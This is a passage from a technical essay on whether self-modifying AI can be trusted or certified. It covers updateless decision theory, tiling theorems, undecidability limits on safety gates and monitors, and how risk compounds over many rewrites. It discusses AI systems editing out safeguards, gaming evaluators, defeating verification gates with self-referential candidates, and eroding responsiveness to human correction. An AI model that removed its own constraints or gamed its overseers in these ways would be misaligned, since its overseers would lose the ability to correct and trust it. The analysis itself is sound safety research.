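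The judgement depends on which modifications are available and on the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. If Monday's planner wrongly expects Tuesday's planner to choose well, it will still trust Tuesday's planner.

A policy here chooses an action based on the present observation, which includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to take a particular action after some other observation. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. Suppose the planner uses the motorway on Monday and also edits its code so that it will use the motorway on Tuesday. Under the effective policy, it uses the motorway on both days and only appears to edit its code. Similarly, a robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron only pretends to solder under the effective policy, then behaves as if it had been rewired.

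### Why an agent might want to bind itself

Some agents have a reason to modify themselves even when their goals are fine. In a standard example called counterfactual mugging, a being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10, so under most decision theories you should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories would want to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay after heads.

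Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its current observation. It pays after heads, so it has no reason to bind itself beforehand.

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. Given an observation *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest value of E(*u* | I do *a* when I observe *o*), where *u* is utility and the agent does not update its original probabilities on *o*. UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, picks the best whole policy.

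*Understanding Trust* shows the difference with a game. An agent chooses between a red button and a green button. The experimenter erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

UDT 1.1 compares all four combinations and chooses green twice, but UDT 1.0 might choose red twice. Suppose UDT 1.0 thinks there is a 90% chance that its other self will press red, whatever it does now. Pressing red is then worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, while pressing green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. Both selves may reason this way and end up with $5.

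If the agent could edit itself on the first try, it would press green and force its later self to press green too, which would guarantee $10. UDT 1.0 therefore doesn't trust its later self in this game, even though both have the same goal and decision rule. Any theorem showing that UDT 1.0 tiles has to exclude situations like this.

### Two quick theorems

The theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the effective policy. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could have walked west, but not for being written in C++. Without an assumption like this, an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Given fairness, every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that does just as well without modifying anything, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

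Demski and his co-authors found this unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one enormous calculation. Monday's planner doesn't have to trust Tuesday's planner, since it has already worked out what Tuesday's planner will do in every case. Under Vinge's principle, an agent must be able to trust its successor without knowing what it will do in every case.

UDT 1.0 comes closer because it makes each choice separately. The second theorem adds the assumption that the agent's choices are coordinated, meaning that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own. The button game violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better overall but the agent rates a single green press below a red one. When the assumption holds, the agent rates the ordinary action in its effective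 policy at least as highly as any self-modification it was going to make.

The proof is valid, but it assumes most of what the theorem was supposed to explain. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes it has a high opinion of its own decisions. The paper calls this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

### The third theorem, step by step

The third theorem replaces this assumption with five narrower ones and has the agent reason about how its later self decides. Suppose Monday's planner expects the following numbers of punctual parcels over two days:

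| | Tuesday by motorway | Tuesday by back road |
|---|---|---|
| Monday by motorway | 180 | 186 |
| Monday by back road | 178 | 182 |

Monday's planner is evaluating an edit that would send the vans by the back road that day and force Tuesday's planner to use the motorway. The theorem shows that some ordinary Monday action is at least as good.

1. *Limited Self-Modification* lets an edit change the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response can't be another edit. *Fine-Grained Fairness* makes the edit worth the same as taking the back road on Monday when Tuesday's planner was going to use the motorway anyway. The edit is therefore worth 178.
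2. With Tuesday still fixed on the motorway, the best ordinary choice for Monday is worth at least as much. It is the motorway, at 180.
3. If Monday's planner could choose freely for both days, it would do at least as well again. The best pair is the motorway on Monday and the back road on Tuesday, at 186.
4. Monday's planner may not know which road belongs to the best pair. By *Faith in Joint Argmax*, it still expects at least 186 if it assumes only that Tuesday's planner will use "whichever road belongs to the best pair". ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
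5. By *Action Coordination*, it is certain that this road is the one that looks best when Tuesday's planner considers its own choice alone. It can therefore replace "whichever road belongs to the best pair" with "whichever road looks best on Tuesday".
6. By *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, it is certain that Tuesday's planner follows UDT 1.0 and so will use whichever road looks best on Tuesday. Assuming this adds no information, so Monday's planner can drop the assumption. An ordinary Monday by motorway, with Tuesday left alone, is therefore worth at least 186.

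Write E(*x*, *y*) for the expected utility of doing *x* on Monday and *y* on Tuesday, and E(*x*) for doing *x* on Monday and leaving Tuesday alone. If an edit looks like *x₀* on Monday and forces *y₀* on Tuesday, the argument is:

value of the edit = E(*x₀*, *y₀*) ≤ max E(*x*, *y₀*) ≤ max E(*x*, *y*) ≤ max E(*x*).

The first and last maxima are over ordinary Monday actions, and the middle maximum is over pairs of actions. Steps 4 to 6 justify the last inequality.

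The best possible edit, which would force Tuesday's planner to take the back road, is worth 186, the same as leaving that planner alone. Monday's planner is therefore indifferent to the edit, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it will make the change. A planner could likewise edit out a safeguard that makes no difference to expected utility.

Action Coordination excludes cases like the button game. Green is part of the best pair of presses, but red looks best to an agent that considers one press alone, so step 5 fails.

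The third theorem satisfies Vinge's principle better than the others because Monday's planner never has to know which road Tuesday's planner will use. Monday's planner also never has to prove that every conclusion Tuesday's planner reaches is true, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in the same form.

### What the assumptions leave out

Demski and his co-authors call their restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". An edit may change the planner's response to only one particular list of orders, so the planner can't rewrite its search routine, which would change its response to thousands of lists at once. An edit also may not force further edits, so the planner can't install a program of later rewrites. They expect that these limits can be relaxed considerably, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because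 at any finite time most of its consequences are still to come.

The other main weakness is the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. Monday's planner needn't know which road its successor will pick, but its estimate of how good that choice will be must be either correct or too high. *Understanding Trust* compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concedes that the assumption almost violates Vinge's principle. A planner that has seen its own mistakes might reasonably doubt its estimate. If the road it rated best had usually delivered about five fewer parcels than it predicted, it should expect 181 parcels from "whichever road comes out best", not 186. An edit that committed Tuesday's planner to a road Monday's planner had tested carefully could then look better than letting Tuesday's planner choose.

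The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's reflective probabilities could make sense of that, but no computer can calculate them. Logical induction is more realistic, but its early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for an updateless agent, which acts on its original probabilities even after evidence counts against them. The paper discusses some repairs, including an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, and conjectures that conditions of this kind would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

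The theorems also describe only when an ideal agent would leave itself unchanged, so they do not cover an agent that needs to improve. An agent that follows UDT already takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, so it gains nothing from a better search method. The delivery planner, however, rewrites itself because its search is slow and misses good routes.

### An error that shrinks on average

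*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned note from 2026 that nobody appears to have reviewed, tries to relax the demand that the agent know how good its later choice will be. Suppose the agent may underestimate that value by up to ε. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the later steps don't enlarge the error, so the conclusion becomes:

value of the edit ≤ value of the best ordinary action + ε.

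The agent may also be slightly unsure about coordination or about its own decision procedure. The note shows that these errors add up too. If the three errors are worth 2, 1 and 1 parcels, a self-modification can look at most 4 parcels better than the best ordinary action.

The note then lets the agent learn over many rounds and argues that, under further conditions, the average error tends to zero. If the argument is right, this is a real advance on assuming perfect knowledge. But the average can tend to zero while some rounds still have large errors. Suppose the error is 10 parcels in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and zero in all the others. After a million rounds the average is only 0.00007 parcels, but the error in the millionth round is still 10. A bad edit in one of the rounds with a large error might remove the part of the agent that learns.

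The result also needs an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related. The simplest version is that learning what the agent does in one situation gives no information about what it does in another. The note offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can settle for the best arrangement within a limited class, or it can try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently.

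The agent can try every combination without making any irreversible edits, by taking ordinary actions that would have the same effect. For the delivery firm, however, the combinations could include routes that need 500 litres. The firm could exclude those routes in advance only if it already had a reliable way to identify them.

Two restrictions remain from the 2025 paper. Each edit still fixes only one response, and the agent uses the same set of probabilities before and after the edit. The note leaves open the case of a successor that has its own learning system and forms its own beliefs, as a newly built successor normally would.

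### Would a fixed top level be enough?

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether all this was necessary. Designers could keep a "fixed meta level", a learning algorithm that the system can never change, and let what the algorithm learns become very powerful. This might make it easier to argue that the system will have desirable properties. The commenter thought current deep learning clearly works this way.

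Demski answered that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results could be strong enough and the solutions looked less suspicious. But he doubted that a fixed learning algorithm would be enough if nobody understood what it had learned. The result might contain agents with their own "opinions about recursive self-improvement". He added that proving what the algorithm eventually converges to wouldn't help much, since an interesting learning system would take too long to converge. The commenter replied that good guarantees about the whole system would imply that any such agents were too contained to improve themselves, but admitted that people were far from being able to give them.

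Each position is reasonable for some systems. If the delivery planner can't edit or bypass its fuel check, that check is a fixed top level, and the fuel limit doesn't depend on a theorem about trusting successors. Keeping only the learning algorithm fixed is weaker protection, because the algorithm doesn't check what the trained system does. As with read-only code, the system could also build a successor that doesn't use the algorithm. Tiling theorems are meant to answer whether it would choose to, and Demski argues that designers should ask this even when they don't intend to allow self-modification. If an AI would remove its constraints given the chance, its designers have to prevent every opportunity for it to do so.

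## What undecidability rules out

If an AI might choose to drop its safeguards, its designers need a gate that catches any rewrite that would remove them. The ideal gate would determine from the text of any proposed planner whether it could ever issue routes above 400 litres. No program can do this for every planner, a limit that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

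The halting problem is to decide, given the text of any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Turing proved that the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops, is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm called Halts could solve it. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs Halts on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of the result. If Halts outputs "stops", Contrary loops for ever, and if Halts outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Halts is wrong about Contrary either way, so Halts can't exist.

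In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for every program.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given planner will ever issue a list of routes that needs more than 400 litres of fuel. To find out whether some program M stops, we could write a planner that runs M first and then, if M stops, issues a list that needs 500 litres. This planner exceeds the limit exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no such checker can exist.

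Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A gate can easily tell whether a rewrite has changed the file that contains the fuel routine by comparing the old and new versions.

### Containing a superintelligence

Shane Legg tried in 2006 to show that nobody could prove an AI friendly. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which began as a 2016 preprint, gave an early argument of this kind from the halting problem. The paper calls a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that correctly predicts harm for any program and any state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program that runs an arbitrary program M and then calls an operation that harms people. A procedure that could judge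 this program correctly for every M would solve the halting problem.

To extend this argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program and that its input may contain any program. They conclude that nobody can contain it with certainty, but accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small. In their preprint, they also note that people use billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee, usually with good reason, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

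The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a machine that ran programs indiscriminately would hardly count as superintelligent.

The conclusion doesn't follow even for a machine that runs arbitrary programs. Suppose the delivery planner runs its input as a program and passes the result to the fuel routine, which blocks every list above 400 litres. This planner can simulate any program, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether its computation will finish. But as long as every list has to pass the check, the planner will never issue one above the limit.

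### A rewrite that is good only if rejected

Moser and colleagues considered improvement instead of harm. A program's true score is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate should accept a candidate exactly when its true score is higher than the current program's.

Suppose the current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on the current program and on the candidate's own text, then does the following:

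- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1.

A gate that accepts this candidate is unsound, because the candidate is then no better than the current program, and a gate that rejects it is incomplete, because the candidate is then an improvement. The gate must always halt, so the candidate also halts and has a definite score.

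The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one attainable score is better than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof adds an explicit method for turning a gate's own code into a candidate that defeats it. They relate this to AI systems that learn to satisfy their evaluator instead of doing what the designers intended. Such a system doesn't need the evaluator's code, since it may learn to predict the verdicts from earlier acceptances and rejections.

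A firm with a sound gate loses little by rejecting this particular candidate. Once the gate has rejected it, the candidate only outputs 1. A programmer could instead submit a plain program that outputs 1 without consulting the gate, and the theorem does not prevent the gate from accepting that program.

### Search, chance and secrecy

The second theorem concerns a gate that only has to find one improvement, which might seem easier than judging every candidate. The gate is a search program that receives the current program and the code that generates the proposals. It must return a proposal that improves on the current program if one exists, and otherwise report that it found none.

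Moser and colleagues make the search program fail by giving it a generator that produces one special proposal, followed by endless copies of the current program. The special proposal runs the search program on this same generator. If the search returns the special proposal, the proposal outputs 0, which makes it a bad choice. If the search returns a copy of the current program, that is no improvement. If the search reports finding nothing, the special proposal outputs 1, so the search has missed the only improvement available.

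Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose a gate accepts every real improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every other candidate with probability at most 1/3. If it tosses ten coins for some candidate, there are 1,024 possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary program can run the gate on all of them and accept the candidate if at least half lead to acceptance. This program would never make a mistake, so it would be the sound and complete gate that the first theorem excludes. Moser and colleagues extend this to gates that may toss more coins for some candidates than for others, as long as they always halt. The result covers only gates whose error bound holds for every possible candidate, and a statistical gate might have a weaker guarantee.

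Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A gate that remembers earlier decisions has the same problem, because in each state of its memory some candidate defeats it. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't an algorithm of the kind they study. The theorems therefore don't rule out human review, but they don't show that it would be reliable either.

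### What a time limit restores

These failures depend on letting programs run without a time limit. Suppose the firm considers only 100 proposals, allows a minute to generate each one, and tests each for ten seconds. A search program can test the current planner and every proposal within two hours, then return the first proposal with a higher proxy score. The search is sound by that measure, and if every proposal is ready in time, it will always find a higher-scoring one if there is one among the 100.

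The self-referential proposal no longer works. It would have to run the entire search to determine its output, and the search includes a ten-second test of the proposal itself. It can't finish the search within ten seconds, so its proxy score is 0.

A similar guarantee holds for tests in a simulated city if the simulation has a fixed length, finitely many possible events and actions, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The planner also needs a time limit for each decision. A computer can then calculate the expected score as a finite sum. If the probabilities or rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, no algorithm can always determine whether one expected score is higher than another, so Moser and colleagues suggest accepting only candidates that are better by a known margin.

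But the guarantee covers only the proxy score, which can rise while the true score falls, as it did for the planner with ten test days. With six tasks and three accepted changes, Moser and colleagues' construction goes like this:

| Accepted changes | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
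| 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

A "slow" program finds the right answer after the time limit, so its answer counts towards the true score but not the proxy score. The example involves no self-reference or deception.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasional retests with a longer time limit, but leave open how much a system could lose between retests if its proposals adapted to the schedule.

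In this example, the proxy score is still a minimum for the true score, because every fast correct answer is a correct answer. After the third change, the program gets at least three tasks right, and any later change that the gate accepts will raise that minimum. Tests give no similar guarantee for a fuel limit, because a planner that keeps to the limit on every tested day still breaks it if it sends out a single 500-litre list on an untested day.

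### Improvements that have no proof

A gate could avoid proxies by requiring a proof that each modification will raise the true score, as a Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, the gate will accept only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many of them.

The argument uses a program G that always outputs 1. Replacing a program *p* with G is an improvement exactly when *p* scores 0. Suppose every such improvement had a proof. A computer could find the score of any *p* by running *p* while going through all possible proofs in order. If *p* scores 1, the run will eventually show it, and if *p* scores 0, a proof that G is better will eventually turn up. But Rice's theorem makes this score undecidable, so at least one improvement has no proof. There must be infinitely many, because otherwise the designers could add the missing ones to the gate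 as a list, and the same algorithm would work.

Under this score, running a new program that works is enough to prove that it works. But it may be impossible to prove that the old program fails, because some programs run forever without the proof system being able to establish that they do. A firm whose planner had been computing for a month without producing any routes would be unlikely to insist on such a proof. If the firm required only a proof that the replacement scores 1, it would accept every real improvement under this score, though it would sometimes replace one working program with another.

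For the fuel limit, the missing proof can be about the new planner. Let T be the gate's proof system, and suppose T is consistent. A planner issues ordinary safe lists, but on day *n* it also checks whether the number *n* codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If so, it sends the whole fleet across the country on 3,000 litres. Since T is consistent, no such number exists, and the planner is safe. But T can't prove this without proving its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the gate must reject the planner. The firm loses nothing, because the same planner without the check would issue the same lists.

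### Will safety survive the next change?

In the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor.

The central theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the rule will preserve that program's safety status. The theorem has three main conditions. The successor's behaviour must depend only on what the present program computes, not on how it is written. A program that never produces output must count as unsafe and have an unsafe successor. The rule must make at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether the rule preserves a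 program's safety status depends only on what the program computes.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example contradicts the preprint's conclusion that even someone who knows the present program is safe can't, in general, tell whether its successor will be. In the example, a program is safe if it produces an output for every input, and the modification rule removes its outputs for every input except 0. No successor is safe, so anyone who knows the present program is safe can predict that its successor won't be. The undecidable question is whether the present program is safe.

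Other rules do cause the problem the preprint describes. Suppose each rewrite replaces the delivery planner with a dormant routine already in its code. Knowing that today's planner stays within the fuel limit doesn't help the firm determine whether the dormant routine will, and no algorithm can determine this for every such routine.

Contrary to the preprint, a system can have a lasting certificate of safety even if its behaviour never stops changing. Suppose that a program is safe if it prints a number other than 7, and that each change adds 1 to the number it prints. A program that prints 6 becomes unsafe after one change, so this rule for changes meets the theorem's conditions. But a program that starts by printing 8 will then print 9, 10, 11 and so on. Its behaviour changes every time, yet a simple induction proves that it will never print 7.

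Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though this restriction somewhat reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. The theorem does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no simple program can judge a general AI, supervising it with a second AI, and the second with a third, will never produce a guarantee either. He applies the argument to proposals such as having AIs debate in front of a judge. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will see only part of what that system does, while one strong enough to follow everything must itself be a self-modifying general AI. That supervisor would also need to be verified, so the top level remains unchecked however many are added.

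The first half of this argument rests on a proof about supervisors that only watch behaviour. If a supervisor tests a planner on a finite, predictable set of days, the planner could keep to the fuel limit on those days and break it on all the others. The supervisor would approve every version of such a planner. But a supervisor can also read the planner's code, and a finite proof about that code can cover every day.

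The second half of the argument assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but designers don't have to build supervisors that way. Milawa's original proof checker stayed fixed, yet it could approve much more complicated checkers when people supplied the proofs. A chain of supervisors can therefore end in a small, fixed program if the systems below it have to prove their claims. The argument is more worrying when every AI in the chain relies on its own judgement and none has to produce a proof.

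### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can determine for every AI whether it is safe. They conclude that designers should build systems from parts already proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve safety, rather than try to certify arbitrary systems after building them. They also conclude that designers should ensure the system always halts.

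Many neural networks are guaranteed to halt because they perform a fixed number of simple operations for each input. The guarantee can disappear when somebody puts a language model in a loop that ends only when the model produces a particular output. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of rounds restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues also suggest a utility function that penalises running time more and more heavily. This gives an agent an incentive to stop but, unlike a counter, does not ensure that it will.

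The claim that safety becomes decidable once a system always halts is true if the system's inputs have a fixed maximum length, because a computer can test them all. But even 100 bits of input, far less than the orders for twenty vans take up, allow about 10³⁰ possibilities. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Even if a program always halts, no general method can decide whether it is safe when its inputs can be any length. For any program M, we can write a second program that receives a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, and outputs "bad" if M has halted and "good" if it hasn't. The second program always halts, and it is safe, meaning it never outputs "bad", only if M never halts. Deciding whether it is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

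Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that checking even a single finite machine may take an impractical amount of computing. The preprint adds that no algorithm can decide which safety properties hold on every possible finite machine, a consequence of a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The firm doesn't need such an algorithm if its planner will always run on the same computer, but it might if the planner could move itself to any hardware.

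Melo and colleagues' most useful proposal is a filter, in which a judge program checks each output before the system releases it and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. The delivery firm's fuel routine is such a filter. It checks one list at a time, so the firm does not need to test every input, but the planner must halt before there is a list to check. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

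### From every program to one program

Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from undecidability. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and other limits "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

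Applied to certification, the strong argument runs:

1. For every gate, there is a program that the gate judges wrongly.
2. So there is a program that no gate can judge correctly.
3. A self-modifying AI would be such a program.

The first step is true if "judges wrongly" includes failing to answer, but the second doesn't follow from it. Any particular program is either safe or unsafe, so either a gate that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it. This doesn't tell us which gate is right, but it shows that undecidability applies to infinite collections of programs and never to a single one. To find out whether a single program is safe, people need a proof, and they can often find one. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof.

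A self-modifying system involves an unlimited collection of programs, because it may have any number of successors, but its designers can choose which successors to permit. Suppose the firm's gate accepts a rewrite only if it leaves the fuel routine and the connection to the vans exactly as they were. The gate only has to compare text, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The firm then needs to prove only once that any program containing this routine in this position stays within the limit, and the proof covers every successor the gate accepts.

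Designers choose the program and its proof together, and accept a sound but incomplete check, which passes no incorrect change but rejects some correct ones. Milawa is a working program that changes part of itself under such a proof, so at least some self-modifying systems can be certified.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They wrote that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that such restrictions are useless for a superintelligence that is supposed to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

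### What a sound gate gives up

How much generality the restriction loses depends on the property that the gate protects. The loss can be small for a limit that a program can check on each output. Adding the fuel routine to any planner that never issues a list above 400 litres, even one whose safety nobody can prove, leaves its lists unchanged because the routine never has to block one. The combined planner's safety is easy to prove. Every safe planner therefore has a provably safe version that behaves the same apart from the time the check takes, so the gate excludes some programs but no safe behaviour.

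The restriction is more severe if the firm wants a guarantee that the planner will always finish, without setting a time limit. Suppose a sound gate accepts only programs that finish on every input. If we number the accepted programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can write a new program that, given *n*, runs program *n* on the input *n* and adds 1 to the result. The new program always finishes, because every accepted program does. But its output differs from program 1's on the input 1, from program 2's on the input 2, and so on, so no accepted program behaves the same way. The gate therefore excludes that behaviour, however the program is written.

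A filter can't ensure that a route planner finishes on every input, because no single output shows that it will finish on the others. The firm can solve this with a timer if it is willing to require routes within an hour. It would then lose any planner that needed 61 minutes, but it can understand that loss and decide whether to accept it.

A fuel routine that nobody may change also can't be improved. If the firm buys more efficient vans, the old routine will keep blocking routes that the new vans could drive on 400 litres. Even if the planner finds a better fuel table, a gate that compares files will reject it. The firm could let people approve changes to the table, or allow changes that come with a proof that the new routine is at least as strict as the old one. The second option still wouldn't allow the longer routes that the new vans make possible.

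None of this helps if no program can recognise a violation. A routine can add up litres of fuel, but no routine can determine from a list of routes whether a van will hit a cyclist, because that depends on the road and the people using it. Solving the halting problem wouldn't change this. In Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, harm is a single labelled operation in the program, which is the easiest kind for a filter to block, but harmful actions in the world have no such label.

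## How small risks add up over many changes

Where no program can recognise every violation, a gate has to rely on tests or judgement, and each acceptance carries some chance of error. Suppose the delivery firm's gate has a one-in-a-million chance of letting through a rewrite that ruins the planner, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance that nothing has gone wrong after N accepted rewrites is

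(1 − 0.000001)^N.

If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of having no failures is 99.9% after a thousand rewrites, about 37% after a million, and about 0.005% after ten million. A 99% chance of getting through a billion rewrites without a failure would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per rewrite. Testing could hardly establish such a low rate, since 95% confidence would require about 300 billion trials without a failure.

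The total risk stays bounded if the risk from each rewrite shrinks fast enough. Suppose the gate gets stricter, so that the *n*th rewrite has a risk of 0.01/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 0.5% for the first, 0.17% for the second and 0.08% for the third. These risks never add up to more than 1%, however many rewrites there are. Mathematicians call a series with a finite total summable. The chance of any failure at all is also at most 1%, even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

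Risks of 0.01/*n* also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so if they are independent, a failure will eventually happen. This can take a long time, since the risks add up to only 14% over the first million rewrites.

### A billion changes by careful reasoning

When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky used this arithmetic in an online discussion to argue against "heuristic" safety, meaning measures that seem likely to help but that nobody can show will work. He put the risk of a design that relied on such measures close to 100%, even if someone else might put it at 60%, because any independent chance that a change will corrupt the AI's goals adds up to near certainty over a billion changes. He wanted methods that would remove the independent chance. He thought this might be possible because a computer chip is highly deterministic, so exact reasoning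 about a program can hold when the program runs. He didn't claim that the result would be perfectly safe.

"Any" is too strong, since a one-in-a-trillion risk per change adds up to only 0.1% over a billion changes. But nobody's informal judgement is reliable to one part in a trillion, so the argument still applies to an AI that approves each change by informal judgement alone.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered much in practice. People predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly reliably without formal proofs, and he asked why an AI should be different. A researcher working on the obstacle answered with a thought experiment in which a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he does, tries to become superintelligent while keeping its values. It makes billions of mostly small changes to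 itself, using careful but imperfect reasoning to decide which ones are safe. The researcher expected the emulation to end up broken or with very different values, unless it worked out how much confidence each change required and then declined to make a billion of them. Formally verified proof was the only way the researcher knew to get enough confidence in most of the changes.

Steinhardt didn't think the emulation captured their disagreement. He mainly objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem lacked concrete examples. He also suggested that an AI could choose successors that are easy to analyse. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that can happen, along with some that can't. If no listed sequence of moves leads to a violation, no real sequence does either. The researcher replied that such methods depend on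 analysing a program in detail, which neither people nor the first AI could do for its millionth successor.

Neither of them settled whether a billion changes require a billion separate judgements. With the delivery firm's fixed fuel routine, one argument covers every change. The emulation could keep an unmodified copy of itself and ask the copy to review its behaviour periodically, which would catch some slow drift that a comparison with the previous version would miss. Editing a thousand lines of code could also count as one change or a thousand, and splitting the edit up doesn't make it a thousand times more dangerous. A risk "per change" means little until someone specifies what counts as one change.

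### Failures with a shared cause

The 37% figure assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the firm's gate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a bug that lets through a ruinous rewrite once in every thousand decisions, and that the gate otherwise never fails. The average risk per rewrite is still one in a million. But the chance of no failure over a million rewrites rises from 37% to 99.9%, because all million decisions depend on whether the gate has that one bug.

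A proof that covers every change helps in the same way, by concentrating the risk in whether the proof and its assumptions are right. That risk can be substantial. A cryptography researcher in the discussion with Yudkowsky recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

Shared causes of failure are harmful when they affect several safeguards at once. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of bad rewrites will together miss one in a million if their failures are independent, but 1% if they all have the same blind spot. One participant in the discussion recommended several fallible layers for this reason. Another replied that an AI more intelligent than its designers would almost certainly find one flaw that defeats them all. Such a failure is more likely if the AI searches for flaws, but the second participant gave no reason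 to think it nearly certain.

People may also notice a bad rewrite and undo it. If the firm catches 99 of every 100 bad rewrites and restores the previous planner each time, the chance of getting through a million rewrites without lasting damage rises from 37% to 99%. Yudkowsky accepted alarms only as a fallback. He thought they might give people a chance to abandon an unsafe design, but that correcting the fault and carrying on would be suicidal. He could be right if the gate is buggy, because after one ruinous rewrite the firm knows the gate has the bug and should expect about one more in the next thousand rewrites.

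Some changes may also make later correction harder. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe a learner that responds to both task reward and human correction, and edits its own update rule. If each rewrite reduced the weight on correction by 1%, less than 0.7% of the original weight would remain after 500 rewrites, even though the learner might do its task as well as ever. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, supported by a small synthetic study, and don't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems. This would mainly affect attempts to correct a system by teaching it. A firm that controls the computer can still restore an earlier version from a backup, even if the current version no longer learns from correction.

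### What a classifier has to give up

A gate can reduce its risk by becoming stricter, but then it will also reject more good changes. In a single-author preprint from March, Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tried to prove how severe this trade-off is. A gate has to meet two conditions:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

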